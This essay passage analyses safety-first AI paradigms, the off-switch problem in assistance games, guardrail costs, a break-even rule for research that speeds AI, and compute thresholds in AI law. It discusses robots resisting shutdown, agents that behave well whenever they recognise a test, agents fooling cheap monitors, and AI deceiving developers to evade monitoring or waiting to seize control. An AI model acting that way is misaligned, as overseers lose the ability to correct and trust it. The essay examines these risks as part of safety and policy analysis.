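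### Assistance games and the off switch

Russell's robot is certain that its goal is to fetch coffee, so it resists anyone who tries to switch it off. He proposes making robots uncertain about what people want. In an assistance game, a person and a robot share one reward function, but only the person knows what it is. The robot has to learn about it from what the person says and does, including any attempt to switch the robot off.

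Suppose a household robot is considering whether to throw out a box of old papers. It thinks there is a 60% chance that its owner wants them gone, which would be worth 10 points, and a 40% chance that they are precious, which would cost 10 points. It can:

- throw them out without asking, for an average of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points;
- switch itself off, for 0 points;
- announce its plan and let the owner switch it off, for an average of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 points.

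The robot expects to do best by announcing its plan and leaving the switch alone, because the owner knows something the robot doesn't. If the robot were certain that the owner wanted the papers gone, it would expect 10 points whether or not it announced its plan, so it would have no reason to protect the switch.

Real owners make mistakes, so suppose the owner makes the wrong decision with probability e, and the robot has probability p of being right about the papers. Announcing the plan is then worth 10p − 10e points, and acting alone is worth 20p − 10. Announcing is better only if e < 1 − p, that is, if the owner is less likely to be wrong than the robot. At p = 60%, the robot accepts correction from an owner who is wrong less than 40% of the time, but at p = 99%, the owner must be wrong less than 1% of the time.

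Ignoring a careless owner gives the owner better results on average if the robot's confidence is justified. But if that confidence comes from a flaw in the robot's model of people, the off switch stops working when the owner needs it most. Designers could keep the robot uncertain for longer by giving it a wide range of possible preferences to consider. However, Dalrymple and colleagues warn that methods for learning preferences are very sensitive to assumptions about how people behave, and that even unlimited data usually fits several different sets of preferences.

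The game also assumes that the robot wants whatever the person wants. A developer would have to build that motive into a learning agent, and Byrnes says nobody knows how to do that for the designs LeCun and Silver favour. Assistance games make the motive more precise and offer a good reason not to give an agent a fixed goal, but a network trained in such a game could still learn a different motive.

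Assistance games remain mostly a subject of university research. Russell and other researchers at Berkeley have trained an assistant that works out what a person is building in Minecraft and helps build it. A mistake there only misplaces a few blocks, so the experiment is better evidence that the method can make an assistant helpful than that a powerful agent would let people switch it off.

### Safe Superintelligence

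When Ilya Sutskever and two co-founders announced Safe Superintelligence in June 2024, they said its only product would be a safe superintelligence and promised to advance capability "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead. The company had about 20 employees in early 2025. By April, it had raised about $3 billion and was reportedly valued at $32 billion.

The public knows very little about its method. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025, Sutskever said that current models generalise much worse than people do. He had ideas about why, but said that researchers could no longer discuss every machine learning idea freely. He hoped to build an AI that cared about sentient life but did not explain how he would train it to care. He was also reconsidering his plan to release nothing before superintelligence, because people may need to see powerful AI to prepare for it.

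Safe Superintelligence does not appear to have published a safety method or a test of one. So outsiders cannot tell what it means by keeping safety ahead, or whether it would stop if capability began to advance faster than safety. It might have good answers to both questions, and secrecy does keep its ideas from developers who would ignore the safety part. But the company offers little evidence that anyone can build a safer paradigm, beyond Sutskever's reputation.

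### Would companies pay the safety tax?

The safety tax is the extra cost, delay or lost performance that a developer accepts in exchange for a safer system. If the tax is high, cautious companies may lose customers to careless ones, and the safer design will protect few people.

LawZero's predictor would cost money to run even if, as LawZero says, it involves no trade-off between accuracy and safety. Suppose a guardrail considers 20 explanations before each action, and each costs as much to compute as the action itself. Running the agent would then cost 21 times as much. If a cheap first check could clear 98% of actions, only 2% would need the full check, and the total would fall to about 1.4 times the original cost. However, the cheap check would then be the obvious target for a dangerous agent to fool.

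False alarms may be the bigger problem. If a guardrail wrongly blocks 1% of harmless actions, an agent has only a 13% chance of finishing a 200-step task without interruption. Raising that chance to 90% would require the guardrail to block no more than about one harmless action in 2,000. Many companies would be tempted to raise the threshold at which it intervenes.

Dalrymple and colleagues think the cost of guaranteed safe AI could fall over time because developers could reuse specifications and verifiers. Suppose ordinary safety testing costs $10 million for each new model, while the new method costs $200 million to set up and $1 million per model after that. The new method becomes cheaper in total from the 23rd model onwards. That would appeal to an industry that shared the cost, but not to a company planning to release five models in the next two years.

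Customers may pay part of the tax. Patriquin reports that large insurers have been reluctant to cover losses caused by AI, and that one research firm expects annual sales of AI trust, risk and security products to reach $21 billion by 2035. These customers want protection from mistakes that could cost them money. A guardrail that stopped an agent from deleting a client's files would sell well, but it might do nothing against an agent that behaved perfectly until it could take control.

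Proofs might help most in getting rival countries to adopt a safer paradigm. Each country could check a proof that the other's AI met an agreed specification, without having to trust the people who produced the proof. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this with nuclear treaties, which countries could ratify partly because each could verify what the others were doing. Each country would still need to know that the AI the other was using was the one the proof covered.

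Even an affordable design may come too late. Wiblin reports that critics of Scientist AI doubt it would be technically sound in practice. They also think LawZero can't catch up because LLMs are improving too fast and cost too much to match. A guardrail made from an existing model could be ready much sooner, but it would start with tendencies learned from human text, which Bengio wants to avoid in the long run.

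### Which of these need a new paradigm?

Byrnes's charge against inventors applies fully only to proposals that need a new and more powerful learning algorithm.

| Proposal | Could developers start from existing models? | Does it need a more capable learning algorithm? |
|---|---|---|
| Scientist AI as a guardrail | Yes, by training an existing model further | No |
| Scientist AI in full | No, LawZero would train it from scratch | It needs a new training method, which might also be more capable |
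| Guaranteed safe AI | Yes, it can check output from any AI | Not for narrow tasks, but perhaps for a model of the wider world |
| Assistance games | Probably, by changing what the training rewards | Not in principle |
| Safe Superintelligence | Unknown | Probably, judging by Sutskever's remarks |

Safe Superintelligence, Sutskever's company, comes closest to what Byrnes has in mind. Sutskever wants AI that generalises as well as people do, and the company promises to advance AI capabilities as fast as it safely can. If it discovered how people learn so much from so little, its safety work would protect the world only as long as nobody else made or copied the discovery.

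The full Scientist AI is a harder case. Bengio told the careers charity 80,000 Hours that the method requires only limited changes to how developers train AI, including a different training objective. If the result were no more capable than an LLM, Byrnes would have little reason to object, because anyone who wanted a dangerous agent could already build one from an LLM. But Bengio and colleagues expect their system to need less real-world data, because it would learn general theories and practise on examples generated from them. An AI that learned much more from the same data would be the kind of advance that worries Byrnes, whatever its inventors intended.

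LawZero therefore faces a conflict between two of its aims. A predictor weaker than the best agents adds little danger but may miss their harmful actions, while one that matches or exceeds them could be a much better guardrail but also a much better planner in the wrong hands. The conflict would be milder if checking a plan took less intelligence than making it, as with mathematical proofs. Bengio and colleagues do not count on this, since they require the guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent. Also, no short program can check every step of a plan that involves people, as one can for a formal proof.

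LawZero could find out how serious the conflict is before it trains a new system from scratch. It could make guardrails from existing models of different sizes, set each to watch a stronger agent in a sealed environment, and measure how much harm each one failed to stop. If guardrails somewhat weaker than the agent stopped nearly all of it, LawZero could protect people without matching the most capable AI.

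## When does a project on a new paradigm reduce more risk than it adds?

A project on a new paradigm brings that paradigm closer, which leaves people less time to prepare, but it may also give them a safer design than they would otherwise have had. A short formula can weigh these two effects against each other, though only as an illustration, because nobody has measured any of the quantities in it.

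### A break-even rule

Suppose preparation lowers the risk of catastrophe from R to R × e^(−kt) over t years. If k = 0.05, each year removes about 5% of the remaining risk. A project that brings the paradigm forward by d years takes away d years of preparation, which multiplies the risk by e^(kd).

Suppose also that the project's design would cut the risk by a share s if developers adopted it, and that they adopt it with probability a. On average, the design multiplies the risk by 1 − a × s. The project helps if the two multipliers together come to less than 1, which happens when

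a × s > 1 − e^(−kd).

With k = 0.05 and d = 3, the right-hand side is about 14%. A design that would cut the risk by 40% and has an even chance of adoption gives a × s = 20%. This exceeds 14%, so a risk of 20% falls to about 18.6%. If the chance of adoption is one in five, a × s is 8% and the risk rises to about 21.4%, because adoption is now too unlikely to make up for the lost time.

The starting risk cancels out of the rule, so two people who put that risk at 2% and 80% should agree on whether a project helps if they agree on the other numbers.

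Three years is a large speedup for one project to cause. With the ten-year wait used earlier and ten equal groups working on the discovery, each group brings it forward by about 1.1 years on average, which lowers the threshold to about 5%. With a hundred equal groups, each brings it forward by about 0.1 years, and the threshold is 0.5%.

These low thresholds make it easy to judge a project too generously. A group competing with nine others loses the race nine times out of ten, and developers may then never use its design, so a has to include the chance of losing. When the group wins, it brings the paradigm forward by 11.1 years on average, and the threshold for 11.1 years is 43%. An inventor therefore can't claim both that others would have made the discovery anyway and that the world will use her design, unless her rivals would adopt it too.

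### Which numbers matter most?

The threshold depends on k and d only through their product, and it is roughly equal to k × d when k × d is small. The table gives the threshold that a × s has to exceed.

| Risk removed per year | d = 0.1 years | d = 1.1 years | d = 3 years | d = 11.1 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0.01 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 3% | 11% |
| k = 0.05 | 0.5% | 5% | 14% | 43% |
| k = 0.2 | 2% | 20% | 45% | 89% |

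The other side of the rule is just as uncertain. If a is between 0.1 and 0.7 and s is between 0.05 and 0.6, a × s is between 0.5% and 42%, which covers most of the table. Nobody has tested a complete safety-first design against a powerful agent, so s is a guess. Adoption depends on the safety tax and on what competitors do. Estimates of d come from simple models and a few historical cases.

The rule is still useful to a funder. At k = 0.05, a project that speeds up AI development by a few weeks needs very little safety benefit to be justified, while one that speeds it up by a decade needs a design that is both much safer and widely used. Most of the disagreement is about projects in between. People also disagree about k, since some doubt that delay helps at all.

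### What does a year of preparation buy?

Byrnes gives several reasons to start safety research long before the system exists. There is probably more than one way to build AGI, and finding out early that one of them is dangerous can still influence which one researchers pursue. Nobody knows how long it would take to solve alignment, and experts can take decades to agree on even a correct argument, as they did with evolution and plate tectonics, so more money at the last minute would not make up for the lost time.

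He also accepts that some safety work has to wait until people know the design. That point is central to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought AI risk to a wide audience. Bostrom assumes that safety research makes moderate progress before AGI exists and then speeds up sharply, because researchers can examine the real system and use it to help them. In his model, the fastest progress lasts weeks to months, then research stays fairly fast for about a year before slowing down.

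If Bostrom is right, k is not constant. Suppose it is 0.05 before AGI exists and 0.4 just afterwards. Losing a year of early preparation then raises the risk by 5%, but a six-month pause once the system exists lowers it by 18%. A project that brought AGI a year sooner but led to a pause that would not otherwise have happened would cut the risk by about 14% overall. Bostrom's slogan for this policy of reaching AGI quickly and then pausing is "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

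The policy depends on someone being able to pause. Bostrom says that the leading developers are at most a few months ahead of one another, and if Byrnes is right that ten chips are enough, a rival could be only weeks behind. The policy also depends on tests of the real system being informative. In one version of Bostrom's model, a system's chance of failing each safety test equals its chance of causing catastrophe, so a system with an 80% chance would pass five independent tests in a row only about once in 3,000 attempts. But an agent that behaved well whenever it recognised a test would pass all of them, and Byrnes expects this kind of agent.

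### Would delay make the jump sharper?

Bostrom also lists ways a pause in AI development could backfire. One is that chips and algorithms may keep improving during the pause. When it ended, developers could use all the accumulated computing power at once, and progress could be explosive. People would also have had no chance to get used to weaker systems first.

This effect would lower k. If safety research removes 5% of the risk each year and cheaper computing adds 2%, k is 0.03, and the threshold for d = 3 falls from 14% to about 9%. If cheaper computing adds more risk than safety research removes, k is negative, so delay increases risk and even a project with no safety design reduces it by speeding things up.

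Computing prices allow a rough estimate of the effect. If computing gets cheaper as fast as the commenter quoted earlier expected, from $200,000 to $30,000 in five years, a three-year delay would give the discoverer about three times as much computing power for the same money. At Greenblatt's rate for AI in general, that is worth about 0.6 standard deviations of human ability, which would make the later jump bigger, but not enormously so.

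The objection is also weaker for the paradigm Byrnes fears than for LLMs. By his figures, the world already has far more chips than the algorithm needs, so there will be a surplus whether someone finds the algorithm next year or four years from now. Someone would have had to find it years ago to avoid that surplus. On Greenblatt's account, though, early versions would be inefficient and expensive, and developers could use hardware that accumulated during a delay to move more quickly through the stage when people can still learn from weaker systems.

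### The cost of delay to people alive now

About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that worked as intended might cure most of the diseases that kill them. Bostrom therefore compares developing it to risky surgery for a fatal condition. He supposes that people now have 40 years left on average and that superintelligence could raise this to 1,400, the life expectancy of someone whose yearly risk of death stayed at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If the choice is between launching at once and never launching, a launch that kills everyone with probability x increases life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which holds for any x below 97%.

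Choosing when to launch gives less extreme answers. Bostrom assumes that the risk of catastrophe falls over time as it does in the break-even rule. If the yearly death rate is m₀ before superintelligence and m₁ afterwards, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + k). He sets m₀ at 2.5% and m₁ at about 0.07%. With k = 0.05, the formula gives 32%, so people facing a 20% risk should launch immediately, and those facing a 50% risk should wait about nine years.

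The death rate of 2.5% is too high for short delays. It comes from spreading the risk of death evenly over 40 years of remaining life, but most people alive today will die decades from now. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.76% of the world's population a year. At that rate, the formula implies that people should launch when the risk is down to about 12%, and that if they face a 20% risk they should wait about ten years.

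However, counting the people who would die during a delay can change the verdict on a project. The design with a one-in-five chance of adoption brought the paradigm forward by three years and raised the risk from 20% to 21.4%, which gives a person alive today a 78.6% chance of reaching a good outcome. Without the project, the risk stays at 20%, but about 2.3% of people die during the extra three years, so the chance is 78.2%. Someone who counted only people alive today would therefore narrowly favour the project, even though it fails the break-even rule.

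People who also care about future generations would accept less risk from AI than people who care only about themselves. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs the danger of AI against other threats to humanity, such as a nuclear war that ended civilisation. If those other threats add up to 0.1% a year, and the risk from AI falls by about 5% a year (k = 0.05), waiting is worthwhile until the risk from AI is down to about 2%. Starting from 20%, that would take 46 years. Binder was still surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble. Binder adds that selfish developers would accept greater risks than that, so spreading safety techniques may not always make the world safer.

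The mathematician Olle Häggström calls Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* an argument for accelerating AI, and finds this "abhorrent" in present circumstances (Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*). Bostrom is more careful than that. When a reader objected that people would quote the paper as a general case for speed, he replied in the discussion of the paper that he would not argue that it is correct to count only existing people. He also planned to analyse the timing that would best protect humanity's long-term future, but left that for later work. His paper shows that delay does real harm, and how to weigh that harm against the interests of later generations is a question of ethics.

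### Choosing what to study

Researchers who want to help without speeding up development can try to keep d small. The simplest way is to choose topics of little use to anyone building the system.

Byrnes does this by dividing the brain into a learning part, which includes the cortex, and a steering part. The steering part is mostly innate and decides what counts as good or bad, so it is the brain's counterpart to a reward function. He discusses this distinction in the Future of Life Institute interview *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous*. He studies the steering part, and has written that the details of the cortex's algorithm are the last thing he hopes people work out about the brain, because they are "extremely helpful for building AGI but only slightly helpful for AGI safety".

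His main project in 2024 was to work out how human social instincts operate, according to *My AGI safety research* (2024), his review of that year. It led to a sketch of how the brain might produce drives such as compassion and the wish to follow norms. He then felt that more neuroscience would bring diminishing returns and spent 2025 on the alignment problem itself, which he compared to wading through waist-deep mud. The next review, *My AGI safety research* (2025), describes two plans, both of which he calls sketchy:

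- Developers could shape an AGI's desires directly, so that it wanted to obey people, follow the law or invent a better solar cell.
- They could write a reward function modelled on human social instincts and let the desires develop from it.

Byrnes compares himself to someone who works on earthquake safety, who expects earthquakes but doesn't want them. The comparison is imperfect because studying earthquakes doesn't cause them, whereas an AI developer could use some of what Byrnes learns. A company that had the learning algorithm could take a reward for curiosity from his work to make its AI more capable, and leave out the reward for compassion.

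He also tells readers in his essays that a simple and immensely powerful algorithm exists and roughly where in the brain to look for it. This is a real drawback, because warnings about AI helped inspire the founding of DeepMind and OpenAI. But by his account, nearly everyone in computational neuroscience and machine learning is already trying to figure out how such learning algorithms work. One more person drawing attention to the cortex can't make much difference. If his work brought the discovery forward by four days, the threshold at k = 0.05 would be about 0.05%, and even a small chance of helping with alignment would be enough.

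### MIRI's private search for a new foundation

In 2017, years before LawZero existed, MIRI began trying to invent a safety-first paradigm. It looked for ways to build AI without gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights that trains nearly all of today's neural networks. It hoped that people could understand an AI built on different foundations well enough to align it. MIRI kept its results private.

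*2018 Update* (2018) announced that most of MIRI's research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the institute unless someone decided to release them, usually for a specific safety benefit. MIRI's main difficulty was that it could not tell in advance whether a discovery would also make AI more capable.

It gave two examples of how a discovery might turn out. Interval arithmetic replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit. If a number is between 4 and 4.41, for example, its square root is between 2 and 2.1. An engineer can use this to work out how large an error could be, but it doesn't make any calculation faster. Probability theory can't recognise a cat in a photograph, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning methods that can. A theory of how to align AI could resemble either, and it might take many years to find out which.

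MIRI also thought secrecy would help its researchers think. Some avoided whole lines of thought because they had not yet worked out whether the results would be safe to share. At retreats where everyone agreed to keep the discussion private, they reported thinking more freely, because they could decide whether to release an idea after they had it. They also saved the time of explaining half-formed ideas that MIRI thought were of little use to outsiders.

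MIRI expected withholding its results to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit and vet researchers, and donors would find it harder to tell whether the work deserved support. Researchers elsewhere would be unable to build on the results or point out mistakes. The longer MIRI waited to release something, the more likely it was that others would spend time rediscovering it.

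Two years later, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reported that the project had "largely failed". Nate Soares, then its executive director, wrote that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He did not know whether it had failed because of how they carried it out, the difficulty of the subject or the theory itself. Progress was also too slow, given how soon they thought AGI might arrive. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the work and others moved on to new experiments.

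Secrecy may have had nothing to do with the failure, since ambitious open research often fails too, but it has made the failure much less useful to everyone else. Outsiders don't know which ideas MIRI tried, so another group could spend three years on the same ones. MIRI might also have found the flaws sooner if more people had been able to look for them. By the break-even rule, the project probably did almost no harm and almost no good, because other developers couldn't use the work.

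MIRI later put policy and public communication ahead of research. *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* explains that MIRI had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, and had been encouraged by how seriously politicians and the public took the danger in 2023. It now wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than people.

### Publishing part of the work

A team can publish the parts of its work that mainly help people make a system safe, such as a way to detect an agent that tampers with its reward, and withhold the parts that mainly help people build one. It can also share different results with different people. MIRI, for example, wanted to keep the option of showing some findings only to other private safety groups or to organisations that took security seriously.

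The objection is that a team can't reliably check its own alignment plan. People who have spent years on a design want it to work, and they will mistake an error they all share for an agreed fact. The reader who corrected Byrnes about LeCun's cost module was able to only because Byrnes had published his objections. In a secret project, a similar misunderstanding could last for years.

Donors have a similar problem. In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a reader asked why a rational funder should choose MIRI over other organisations. One employee, speaking personally, replied in part that a research push in 2020 and 2021 had been "absolutely the right bet" although it had produced essentially nothing. The employee may be right, since a good bet can still lose, but a donor who has not seen the research cannot tell whether this was one.

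The break-even rule gives a rough way to decide what to release. Suppose a secret design has an even chance of adoption and would cut the risk from 20% to 16% if adopted, for an average risk of 18%. Publishing it would let critics find flaws, and the improved version would cut the risk to 14% if adopted. If publication also brought the paradigm forward by six months, the average risk at k = 0.05 would be about 17.4%, so the team should publish. If it brought the paradigm forward by two years, the average risk would be about 18.8%, so the team should keep the design private or show it only to a few trusted critics.

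Another drawback of complete secrecy is that other developers can't adopt the design. Secrecy makes sense only for a team that expects to build the system first and then protect the world with it, or that plans to release the design later. Safe Superintelligence may be such a team.

### Questions for a proposal

Funders will never have good estimates of all four numbers. They can still ask a team for answers that bear on them:

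- Which result would be useful to someone who ignored the safety part? The answer gives a rough idea of d, because these are the results that others will copy.
- What is the alignment plan, in enough detail for a critic to attack it? Without one, nobody has a reason to believe any value of s above zero.
- What finding would make the team stop? A team that can't name one will probably treat every result as a reason to continue.

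MIRI's history shows that a team can answer the last question and act on the answer. Its founders set it up in 2000 to bring about superhuman AI as fast as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky then concluded that this assumption was wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment in about 2003. In 2020 it also gave up its largest project.

Suppose a company wants to build warehouse robots that plan a whole day's work using a world model trained on video. It calls them controllable because the planner rejects any plan that breaks a list of rules. A competitor would want the world model and the planner, but could delete the rules in an afternoon. To enforce the rule against misleading the staff, the company relies on a neural network trained on the staff's own ratings. This proposal is at least specific enough to test, since critics could have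 the planner search for misleading plans that the network approves and count how many it finds.

The company could promise to stop increasing how far ahead its robots plan if they hide more mistakes as they plan further ahead. If the company refuses, a funder should be wary. Suppose the company brings the paradigm forward by three years and has a 90% chance of using its own design in the systems that matter. At k = 0.05, its rules would have to cut the risk by more than 15% to make up for the lost time.

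Now imagine a non-profit designing a chemistry adviser to be safe. Like Scientist AI, the adviser would only answer questions. The non-profit also hopes to train it on a hundredth of the data that an LLM needs. Every AI company would want that training method, and few would care about the rest of the design. If others copied the method and the paradigm came three years sooner, the threshold would be 14%. A one-in-five chance of adoption multiplied by a 30% cut in risk would give only 6%.

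But the non-profit could test its safety design without the new method, by first building the adviser from an existing model. That might speed up the new paradigm by a tenth of a year or less, and the threshold would then be 0.5%. A funder could pay for that part alone. The non-profit could invite outsiders to try to turn the adviser into an agent that plans and carries out experiments, and agree to drop the design if they succeeded within a month.

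Finally, imagine two researchers who study the safety of a future paradigm without trying to build it. They train very simple agents with different reward functions in a simulated village, and record which agents still help a neighbour when nobody is watching. A company could use their simulator, and perhaps a reward for curiosity if they published one, but little else. Their plan is a few pages of code that anyone can run and criticise. They would stop if the results changed completely whenever they changed the learning algorithm, because their findings would then be unlikely to apply to an algorithm nobody has invented yet.

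If their work brought the paradigm forward by a tenth of a year, had a 10% chance of influencing its designers, and cut the risk by a tenth when it did, it would pass the break-even test with a × s = 1%. A 20% risk would then fall to about 19.9%.

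## Could governments or funders slow work that needs little computing power?

Most laws on frontier AI apply only to developers who use enormous computing power to train it. Byrnes guesses that brain-like AGI would need very little, so a small team might build it without being covered by any of these laws. But the best-known companies looking for a new paradigm are few and have raised very large sums, so their investors may have influence over them that legislators lack.

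### What the laws measure

Legislators base thresholds on computing power because a developer can calculate it before training begins and inspectors can check it against records of chips and electricity. It has also been a fair guide to what an LLM can do, and a high threshold exempts universities and small companies.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶. New York uses the same figure but applies it only if the computing also cost more than $100 million, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI, also used a threshold of 10²⁶, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances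 frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. President Trump revoked the order in 2025.

Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that the enacted law covers models above 10²⁶ FLOP and puts heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Under an earlier text of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a smaller developer of such models must publish a basic report on each model it releases, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A large developer must also publish and follow a safety plan and, from 2028, pay for an independent audit every year.

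A start-up with a billion dollars from investors and no sales would be exempt from the audit, because investment is not revenue. It could still cross the other threshold, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. At the price quoted earlier, $200,000 for 3 × 10²³ FLOP, that run would cost about $67 million, which AMI Labs or Ineffable Intelligence could afford.

| Training run | FLOP | Cost at that price | Above the EU threshold? | Above the three states' 10²⁶? |
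|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's guess for brain-like AGI | 2 × 10²² | $13,000 | No | No |
| A human lifetime, by one commenter's estimate | 3 × 10²³ | $200,000 | No | No |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | $13 million | Yes | No |
| An early AGI 1,000 times less efficient than a person | 3 × 10²⁶ | $200 million | Yes | Yes |

Byrnes's guess is 1/500 of the European threshold and 1/5,000 of the American one. The last row is Greenblatt's scenario, in which the first versions of a new paradigm run on big clusters. The existing laws would apply to those versions, but the American state laws would stop applying once the method became three times as efficient, and the European law once it became thirty times as efficient.

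The wording of the laws could also matter. The Illinois bill covers only models trained on "a broad data set", and lawyers could dispute whether that describes a superlearner that starts with no human text and gathers its own experience. Several duties also begin only when a developer releases a model, and the European law exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes expects superintelligence to arrive before its developers release anything. Research this cheap would not need early revenue, and engineers could keep improving the system instead of preparing it for customers.

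The incidents in the Illinois bill include an AI deceiving its own developer to get around monitoring, in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. This is close to what Byrnes fears most. The developer must report such an incident if the model took more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, but the bill only encourages a report for models trained with less.

Governments can also restrict a system because of what it can do. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk for reasons such as its abilities or its number of users. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with American export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials judged that it had similar capabilities. Governments can use these powers whatever paradigm a system is based on, but only if officials know that the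 system exists.

Lowering the threshold to 10²² FLOP would make the law cover Byrnes's training run and a great deal of ordinary research. Ten H100s running at full speed pass 10²² FLOP in 12 days, and training GPT-3 took about 30 times that much in 2020. By comparison, Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says that only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ FLOP today, and cites a projection of more than 200 by 2030.

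Biden's order set a lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Inspectors can recognise such a model by its training data, but to recognise a brain-like learning algorithm they would have to read and understand its code.

### Small experiments and many hands

Byrnes thinks AGI will come from researchers who play with toy models and post their papers on arXiv, which doesn't require peer review, and their code on GitHub. He calls regulating this "a hell of an ask" and thinks it so unlikely that discussing it is a waste of time. He expects that once the method is known, tens of thousands of groups around the world will be able to train a superintelligence from scratch. Knowing the location of every large data centre would then help a government only slightly.

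This argument is strong for the period after the discovery. If 20,000 groups can use a published method and 99.9% of them obey a law against it, 20 groups do not, and one of them may be enough to cause the harm the law was meant to prevent.

A law can delay the discovery without stopping everyone who is searching for it. In the simple model used earlier, if 100 equal groups would be expected to take ten years, a law that made 80 of them stop would raise the expected wait to fifty years. Researchers who want jobs, grants and colleagues would find it hard to ignore such a law, even if nobody could inspect their computers.

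### The encryption precedent

Byrnes also cites American export controls on encryption. In the early 1990s the United States treated strong encryption software as a munition, so exporting it required a licence. He writes that these restrictions "utterly" failed to stop the software from spreading and that courts struck them down as unconstitutional.

He is right that the software spread. Philip Zimmermann released his encryption program PGP in 1991, and copies soon left the United States over the internet. Its supporters later printed the source code as a book, which they could export legally, and scanned it back into a computer in Europe.

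The courts were less decisive than Byrnes suggests. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish his encryption program. A federal district court ruled in 1996 that source code is speech and that the export licensing rules restrained it unconstitutionally. A panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed 2–1 in 1999, but the court withdrew that decision so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules in January 2000, before the rehearing, and a judge dismissed the case in 2003. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit also held that the First Amendment protects source code, but it did not decide whether the export rules were valid. The Supreme Court never ruled on the question.

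American judges sometimes block publication. In 1979, one barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper published similar information. A paper about a toy model would be much harder to suppress, because its authors could truthfully say that the model does nothing impressive. Byrnes finds it hard to imagine such papers ever being treated like nuclear secrets, even if that were a good idea.

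A government could instead regulate the training of certain systems and not the publication of papers. That would be easier to defend in court, since running a program for two weeks is less like speech than publishing it. But the training would be hard to detect, because officials would have to find ten chips in an office or a university basement.

### An agreement that restricts research

MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a draft international agreement in 2025 that would restrict research as well as computing. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and developers would have to declare runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to keep it at a registered and monitored site. Inspectors would track chips and check how their owners used them. Members would also outlaw research that brings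 superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. To detect such research, inspectors would interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers.

These limits are far stricter than any law now in force, but a developer in Byrnes's scenario could still evade them. His training run of 2 × 10²² FLOP is just large enough that the developer would have to declare it. But the run would use only ten H100s, which is below the limit of 16, so chip monitoring would probably not catch a developer who failed to declare it. The agreement would have to rely mainly on its research ban against a paradigm like this.

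A ban on research into new paradigms would interfere with academic freedom far more than a limit on data centres. The next paradigm might come from neuroscience, and a ban broad enough to cover theories of how the cortex learns could also stop work on epilepsy or stroke. Officials could write a narrower ban if they knew which ideas were dangerous, but other people could then use the list of forbidden topics to find those ideas.

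Enforcement would be difficult too. Inspectors might hear about a project with fifty staff from someone who had left it, but they could easily miss two people working at home. Each country would suspect its rivals of running secret programmes, and a search that found nothing would not prove there were none.

Supporters can reply that most scientists obey the law and share their profession's norms. When He Jiankui announced in 2018 that twin girls had been born from embryos whose genes he had edited, other scientists condemned him and a Chinese court sent him to prison. This suggests that rules can keep forbidden research rare. But if takeoff is as sharp as Byrnes expects, a single violation of an AI agreement could affect everyone, whereas He's violation affected a few children.

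Byrnes thinks that if someone made the discovery anyway, a deliberate slowdown would require one group to be far ahead and keep the algorithm secret. He expects this to gain months at best. Secrecy would also exclude outside researchers who might notice that the system was unsafe.

### Campaigns aimed at LLMs

Byrnes complains that today's campaigns concentrate on LLMs. A researcher who wants to replace LLMs can tell a campaigner, "Clearly we are on the same team!", and continue work that Byrnes considers more dangerous.

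The PauseAI volunteer quoted earlier, who objects to more capable AI in any paradigm, thought any effort to build more capable and more general AI should be "very illegal" unless its developers could make a robust case that it was safe. The volunteer conceded that restricting research would be much harder than restricting companies, so campaigners might have to start with the biggest developers, a policy popular with voters of all parties. But the first laws would apply mostly to companies that make LLMs, which would give a rival paradigm an advantage until later laws covered it too.

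Byrnes had already imagined another reply. People had warned about AI in general terms since Alan Turing, 75 years earlier, but hardly anyone listened until campaigners could point to LLMs that the public had seen. He admits that he has no real answer to this.

He offers little evidence that inventors can turn the campaigns to their own advantage. He shows that researchers describe their work in words that suggest safety, but he names no campaign or regulator they have won over. LeCun, the best known of them, openly dismisses the campaigners' fears. The risk seems greater when legislators write detailed rules, because a company could then argue that its system is not the kind of AI that worried people.

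### A call for ways to slow down

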